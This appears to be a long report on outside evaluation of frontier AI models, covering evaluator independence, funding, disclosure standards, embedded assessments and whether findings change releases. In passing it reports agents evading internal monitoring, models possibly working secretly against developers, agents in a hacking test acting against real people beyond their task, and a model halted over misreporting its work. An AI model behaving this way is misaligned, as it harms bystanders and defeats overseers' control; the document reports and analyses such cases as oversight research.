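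METR's figures don't prove Mowshowitz right, because the interval includes values well below 2 and the stricter reading of the policy gives about 1.7. But Anthropic's position now depends on a narrow reading of its own rule and an uncertain estimate that falls below 2, which suits the company. The charge of gaslighting goes too far, since Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish a conclusion that contradicted the public August report. The complaint about the missing number is fair, because although Anthropic has a number, 2, it has no published rule for what to do when its estimates fall on both sides of it.

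### How much of the original independence is left

Developers have some influence on Epoch's index, since they pay Epoch for other work and run some of the tests whose results it collects. But no developer controls how Epoch combines the scores, whereas Anthropic controls most of the steps in its own version.

| Step | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the formula | Epoch and its co-authors | The same formula, in Anthropic's adaptation |
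| Choosing the benchmarks | Epoch | Anthropic |
| Testing Claude models | Epoch and other testers | Mostly Anthropic |
| Fitting the index | Epoch | Anthropic |
| Publishing the data | Public dataset | Index values, without a list of the benchmarks behind each one |
| Deciding what the result means for safety | Anyone | Anthropic, with occasional outside review |

The formula is the part that least needs to come from outside, because it's the easiest to check. Even a sound formula gives misleading results if the scores or the choice of tests are slanted.

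A company has good reasons to keep its own index. Anthropic can include unreleased models and unpublished tests, which may reveal an acceleration months before Epoch's public data could. In April, it also reported that its own rate of progress had increased by a factor of up to 4.3, which it had no obvious need to publish. The name "Anthropic ECI" is more of a problem, because it suggests a version of an independent measurement, although Anthropic produces the index in-house.

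METR's November work restored some independence to the interpretation. METR chose its own comparison period, tried other analyses and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had. But its main measurement was still Anthropic's index, which was built mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

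## How evaluators depend on the companies they assess

In November, METR contradicted Anthropic using data that only Anthropic could provide, and Anthropic decided how much of that data METR could publish. Most outside evaluators are in a similar position. They choose their methods and write their own conclusions, but they need the company's help to learn anything an ordinary customer couldn't.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, classes Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of invited testers as a "second party". The speaker reserves "third party" for evaluation with wider access, where any user, journalist or researcher can report a fault, and considers this the most independent kind. By that definition, most of the external evaluators in a system card are second parties.

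### Permission, time and depth of access

Testing a model before its launch requires the developer's permission, and the developer may want a say in who does it. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing some of the company's internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These controls are reasonable for people who will read secret documents, but OpenAI could also use them to exclude a critic.

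OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publicly report its requests and any that OpenAI declines, so a refusal would at least embarrass OpenAI.

Evaluators often get permission shortly before a launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the first four periods in the table, and the last comes from Anthropic's September system card.

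| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the British institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

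When evaluators have only a week, a team that finds a fault in its harness on the fifth day can't repeat much of the test, because some coding tasks take an agent close to 20 hours. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and rerun those with doubtful results. A longer evaluation also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

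Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. White-box access covers all of the internal workings and lets evaluators retrain the model. Shallower access increases the risk of a false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

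Evaluators who get deep access only to a finished model can be too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious damage inside the company before its release, and that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer this deeper kind of evaluation. The argument is still right about dangers that arise during development, but it matters less for ordinary benchmark scores, which are supposed to describe the finished product.

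### Free computing and payment

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR has never accepted funding from an AI company. Its income comes mainly from donations, including grants from Schmidt Sciences and the British institute, and money raised through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED. A small part comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

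METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". As examples, Barnes said that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models, and that METR accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed under half its funding. METR has since stopped taking donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

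The free computing is harder to give up. Epoch AI's budget for the Erdős test allowed up to $20,400 per model, so an evaluator that compares a dozen models and repeats its tests could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars. Free use of a model to test that model is hard to object to, because the company is only supplying the thing to be tested. Ongoing free use for other research is closer to a gift, and a company that withdrew it would disrupt METR's everyday work.

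Some evaluators also take money from the companies they assess. OpenAI pays willing assessors directly, subsidises their use of its models, or does both. Payment can't depend on the findings, but evaluators still have an interest in getting another contract.

One of OpenAI's newest assessors has an even closer relationship with the company. Goodfire develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model, and OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would use them to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but helping a company debug its training runs is a different service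 from assessing its models independently.

### Who approves the report

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, a tester may publish its work for non-commercial research if OpenAI first reviews the text and approves it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes all results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself, so a tester could need permission even to explain what it had agreed to.

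Other excerpts are less strict. Most information stops being confidential after two years, unless it is a trade secret, and one clause exempts non-commercial research on models that OpenAI has released to everyone. For an ordinary benchmark, the terms mostly cause delay, because a tester can buy access after launch and rerun the test. They matter more when a tester finds something alarming in a version that is never sold.

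OpenAI's review also covers factual accuracy, and a company can reasonably correct a wrong date or a misread setting. But whether a result shows a dangerous ability is often a matter of interpretation, and the contract excerpts don't limit OpenAI's approval rights to factual errors. In practice, OpenAI has approved several separate reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier o1 model.

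METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each company a confidential report and asked which private details it could disclose before writing the public report itself.

In its autumn work at Anthropic, METR had to let the company remove any non-public information. In exchange, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly where the gaps were. OpenAI's published 2025 terms did not guarantee this. However, METR found some removals hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

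Companies also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal and sensible for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a disappointing score on a mathematics test.

### The next invitation and the next job

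An evaluator that needs a company's permission has to consider whether it will get permission again. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end in January 2027. The two organisations then intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report while negotiating access for the fuller assessment.

Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't end these relationships. OpenAI named METR as an assessor 11 days after METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. OpenAI had also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a second test of its monitoring, although METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) had described several ways for an agent to avoid that monitoring. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it would attract attention. A company could stop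 inviting a small group without anyone outside noticing.

Individual evaluators also have careers to consider. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between AI companies, the charities that fund safety research and the groups that assess the companies. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre and at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now leads Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman counts among the supposedly independent groups. Two of the assessors OpenAI now uses, METR and Transluce, are connected through Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

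None of these moves is improper, and Hedley's years at OpenAI may well make Guidelight better at its job. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a former employee's judgments reflect experience or loyalty. The prospect of a future job at an AI company may influence evaluators more than a past one, because AI companies pay far more than charities.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The main attempt to set rules for these relationships comes from evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, which ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The Forum's later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) recommends the standard.

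AEF-1 requires that the company being assessed "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes whether a competitor owns shares in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 also requires that the evaluator have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't describe concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

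The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 adds terms on payment and editorial freedom for embedded assessors, who are evaluators with continuing access inside a company. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Under these terms, AI companies should not own or govern the assessors or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The terms still allow payment for the assessment itself.

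Under the letter's terms, assessors keep full editorial control. The company can ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The funding condition deals most directly with the fear of losing the next contract, but the letter doesn't say who would pay.

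Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and they benefit from a reputation for independence. They also know best where companies have obstructed them, which is probably why the letter is so specific about redactions and access to staff. The risk is that evaluators would limit the companies' power more carefully than their own conflicts of interest.

### Bak-Coleman's two objections

The first part of Bak-Coleman's critique, published on 28 November 2026, is mostly about money. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to a "Cleaner Futures" institute that assesses oil companies with money from their investors, and doubts that anyone would call it independent.

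METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network of funders and evaluators and believes the network fails it.

Some evaluators are tied to the companies they assess through their donors. METR, for example, receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Such a donor gains as a shareholder if an evaluator finds Anthropic's models safe, but may be readier to fund an evaluator that finds danger, since the donor gives money because AI seems dangerous. It therefore isn't obvious how such a donor would influence an evaluator. METR's November report was bad for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public,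 so the donors' shares didn't lead to a favorable result at least in that case.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the second part of the critique, is about the gaps in that standard. It is the stronger of the two parts because its examples are easier to check.

The checklist question on employment covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could correctly answer "No" to this question. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them, and another evaluator could follow the checklist without disclosing such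 talks.

Two of Bak-Coleman's other cases involve people who had previously worked for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt contributed to the GPT-4o system card and consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that tested GPT-4o and other models on mental health.

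Disclosure rules in medicine and the natural sciences usually cover the past several years. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Cunningham had left OpenAI less than a year before METR's report appeared, so that rule would have covered the case. Adding a similar period to AEF-1 would add almost no work for evaluators, and it's hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

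AEF-1's rule on control also has a gap, because it covers the company under assessment but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and 19 months later Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

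OpenAI's main risk is that its training methods could reach a competitor through Goodfire, which the competitor partly owns. A slanted public report is a smaller danger because most of Goodfire's findings will go to OpenAI's own staff. Goodfire had announced the investment, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and accepted the risk. Readers of anything Goodfire publishes about OpenAI still deserve to know whether a rival has a stake in Goodfire.

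Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Adding questions to the checklist would easily fix the first two problems. A form can do little about the third, because nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back. Reducing that hope would require changing who grants access or who provides the funding.

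### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are supposed to solve the problem of short and shallow access. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would bring them in, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that they would have "employee-like access" at his company too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November.

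| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
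| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

These four projects go into much more depth than a week with a finished model allows, and all of them focus on behaviour and monitoring. None is meant to check the capability scores in OpenAI's launch tables, though Transluce's review is a good template for how someone could do that.

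The assessors have much less access than an employee, as Transluce itself says. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

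OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz was glad the projects were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI into them, but thought they didn't fulfil Altman's promise. His view seems fair, because outsiders can now examine an unfinished model in a way they rarely could before, but on terms OpenAI has set.

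The new publication terms are better than those of 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand the removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to discuss its restrictions "meta-transparency".

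Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This lets it appeal beyond the people it is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Apollo previously worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent models from scheming, and will now examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting human control. The earlier work is a large part of why Apollo is qualified, but it could also make Apollo slower to see faults in an approach it helped study.

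### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The terms on talking to employees were especially sensitive because OpenAI had announced five weeks earlier, on 9 October, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press reported OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem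 was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true. A person whose job is to inform an evaluator may share something the company has told staff to keep secret, and a company may enforce a vague rule more strictly against an employee who has become inconvenient.

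The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has seen a colleague lose their job after a dispute about METR will probably be more cautious. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Clear rules on who may talk to an assessor, like those in Apollo's agreement, would make an accidental breach less likely, but they also let the company decide which employees the assessor hears from first.

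Korbak later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, but the published terms support him on one point, that the assessors do not have an employee's access.

### How much separation is practical

The best argument for tolerating some of these ties is that few people can do the work. Barnes explained that METR has to judge increasingly complicated safety arguments that depend on how a company trained its model. It therefore tries to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and has to compete with those companies on pay. Excluding everyone with a recent job, contract or research project at an AI company would make evaluators more independent, but it would also remove many of the people best able to spot a misleading claim.

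The shortage of experts is a good argument against a total ban, but it doesn't excuse incomplete disclosure. Medicine has faced the same shortage. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a company, or to a maker of a competing product, join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator who is discussing a job with Anthropic could explain how its training works and leave the conclusions to colleagues. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

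Scarce expertise also doesn't explain why evaluators need free computing from the companies. Charities or governments could pay for it instead. That would leave less money for hiring, but it would remove this dependence on the companies.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that more access wouldn't be enough either. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still give the public very little to check. METR's report on Anthropic came after 11 weeks of work and was heavily redacted. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing any results about that model. Only the board committee will receive Transluce's complete findings.

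## Whether outside results change release decisions

A company may do nothing after an outside evaluator finds a serious fault in its model. Four researchers at the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, tried to measure how often companies act on such findings. Their count is the best evidence so far, but it can't include what companies do in private, so individual cases matter too.

### The Belfer Center's count

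The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

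A company's response counted only if it was specific and proportionate to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and credit the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

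Requiring public credit makes the result easy to check, but it leaves out problems that companies fixed privately. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems, the share with a real response would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies also sometimes credit outsiders only as a group. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describes several outside hacking tests without naming the testers.

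Other gaps could make companies look more responsive than they are. The study could count only findings that reached the public, and companies often review reports before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists several ways to handle findings from evaluators who work inside a company, including one in which the public wouldn't even learn that an assessment had taken place. A documented repair may also have failed, or the company may have been planning it anyway.

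The 86% figure is therefore strong evidence that companies seldom explain publicly what they did about a finding, but much weaker evidence that they ignored it.

### Repairs, risk ratings and delays

A company can respond to a bad result by repairing a safeguard, changing its estimate of the risk, or holding back the model. Repairs are the least disruptive, because the launch can usually go ahead on time, and they are also the easiest to find in the public record.

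In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attack their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the arrangements as voluntary. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over its session and posed as the customer on other websites. The product was already on sale, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

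The institutes attacked early versions of Anthropic's filters before the company deployed them, and one attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. This is among the clearest evidence that outside testing improved a product before launch, though the account comes from Anthropic itself.

Safeguards have improved since. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. But the institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Companies sold many of those systems anyway, so finding a way past the safeguards isn't enough to stop a release.

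Such a finding led to a withdrawal only after a government intervened. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that officials suspected users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic disputed. The company disabled both models for all customers.

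Researchers at Amazon had found the weakness. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after weeks of negotiations and after Anthropic had added protections against the problem. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Amazon has a stake in the results of such evaluations, since it sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops competing ones, but its finding was specific enough for Anthropic to act on.

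Changed risk ratings are harder to trace to a particular test. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic attributed one of its risk judgements to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking evaluations. One such disclosure was the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose security team had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Agents in a routine hacking test, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

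No benchmark score would have revealed this, because the agents did it outside the task. Anthropic still released the models. The institute's report may have made little difference to its judgement, because several companies had disclosed similar incidents that summer.

Companies have also delayed models on their own initiative. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over concerns about whether it stayed within its authorised task and accurately reported what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI reached it.

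Two months later, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "we found" the filters against misuse were below the standard a stronger model needs. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were already working inside Anthropic as evaluators and may have contributed, but Amodei doesn't credit them in his explanation of the delay.

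| Case | Who found the problem | Repaired safeguard | Changed risk rating | Delayed or withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Yes | None documented | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic; outsiders confirmed the ability | Not the main response | Risk of misalignment higher than before, but still "very low" | Withheld from general release |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | Yes | None documented | Withdrawn on government orders |
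| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Several companies and the British institute, through incidents | Unclear | More uncertainty | No |
| OpenAI's halted model, September 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | None documented | Halted by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic, by its own account | In progress | None documented | Delayed by six weeks |

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

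Anthropic's limits on the release of Mythos Preview are the strictest a company has imposed because of what a model could do. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. They found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model but gave it only to selected organisations, mostly maintainers of important software, for defensive use.

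Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had concluded under that policy, its safety framework, that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have allowed it to sell the model. Withholding it was probably the cautious choice, but an outsider who knew the framework and all the test scores could not have predicted the decision.

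Anthropic could learn little more about Mythos Preview from outside benchmarks. It ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, the hacking test that Amazon used for its Nova model, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic judged that the test was no longer informative enough. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview clearly improved on Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.67, but neither score is a measure of whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

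External evaluators had harder tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

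| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment. The model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A later version of Mythos passed all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

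Other outside testers examined whether the model could do AI research. It rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But they had too little time to let the model run many experiments, and they considered the task unusually easy to automate because the model could quickly check its own results.

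Anthropic says it included external results in its overall risk assessment, which found catastrophic risk to be low and did not require the company to withhold anything. It attributes the decision to restrict the model to what its own testing had found in real software. A poor result from the British institute would hardly have changed that decision, since Anthropic's staff already had working attacks.

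The outside tests mattered more for whether others should believe Anthropic, since a company can gain publicity by calling its product too powerful to sell. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the episode, points out that the institute had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023 and could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms. Its results confirmed that the improvement was real, but they could not show whether withholding the model was the right response or whether the chosen partners were the right people to have it.

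### What METR could change in a risk report

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is a good example of how far an outside reviewer's influence goes, because METR published the dates and the disputed wording. The February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had mastered most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

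The most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so sixteen such answers can't establish that the risk is very low.

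Anthropic contacted the five employees who first gave a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but not the employees who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested saying that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

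METR expected Anthropic to correct this. On 27 April it sent the company two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The second version dropped one significant criticism and one minor one. For later models, METR also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

The review came too late to affect the release. METR officially began on 6 March, sent its first list of disagreements on 25 March and finished a draft on 14 April. By the end of April, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review didn't cover.

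METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second reason is sound, but it was not available before the release. A reader with METR's standards would have had to ask for more evidence then, and Anthropic could have refused.

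Anthropic could also have blocked METR from publishing the review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, and it had better terms by the time of its autumn investigation of Anthropic.

### From occasional tests to regular ones

In 2024, people who followed AI safety complained that the leading companies barely used external evaluators. METR, called ARC Evals in 2023, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their releases that year but seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had recently shared models with the UK AI Safety Institute, but only with their safety training in place.

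A year later, the complaint no longer applied to some companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator of external testing lists nine outside organisations that assessed GPT-5, including CAISI and the British institute. It lists two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British institute and Apollo Research. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outside testers but didn't name them. The Chinese developer Z.ai had worked with a research academy under China's industry ministry. The indicator's entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

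The indicator also records when the testing finished. OpenAI's outside tests ended after its staff were already using the model widely, while xAI said its outside tests ended before that point. Tests that end this late can still affect a public launch, but they can't protect the company from a model its staff already use. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, so the comparison depends on how reliable those are.

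Outside testing has since become routine at the largest American companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). But developers still produce most of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card.

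Voluntary access can also end. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the British institute, which it had never done before. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its new models. METR had published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 three days before Kelly's article, so Anthropic was still using outside evaluators but choosing which ones.

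The institute has continued to test OpenAI's models. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest attack simulation the institute had built. Both models were already on sale when the public learned of the results, though OpenAI may have known them earlier.

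## Who should design and run the tests: laws, standards and proposals

Anthropic could release Claude Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the British institute because their arrangement was voluntary. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to write rules on outside testing. Most only require companies to disclose how much outside testing they arranged, and hardly any address who should write the tests.

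### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show compliance by other means, but the Commission could enforce the Act's duties from 2 August 2026.

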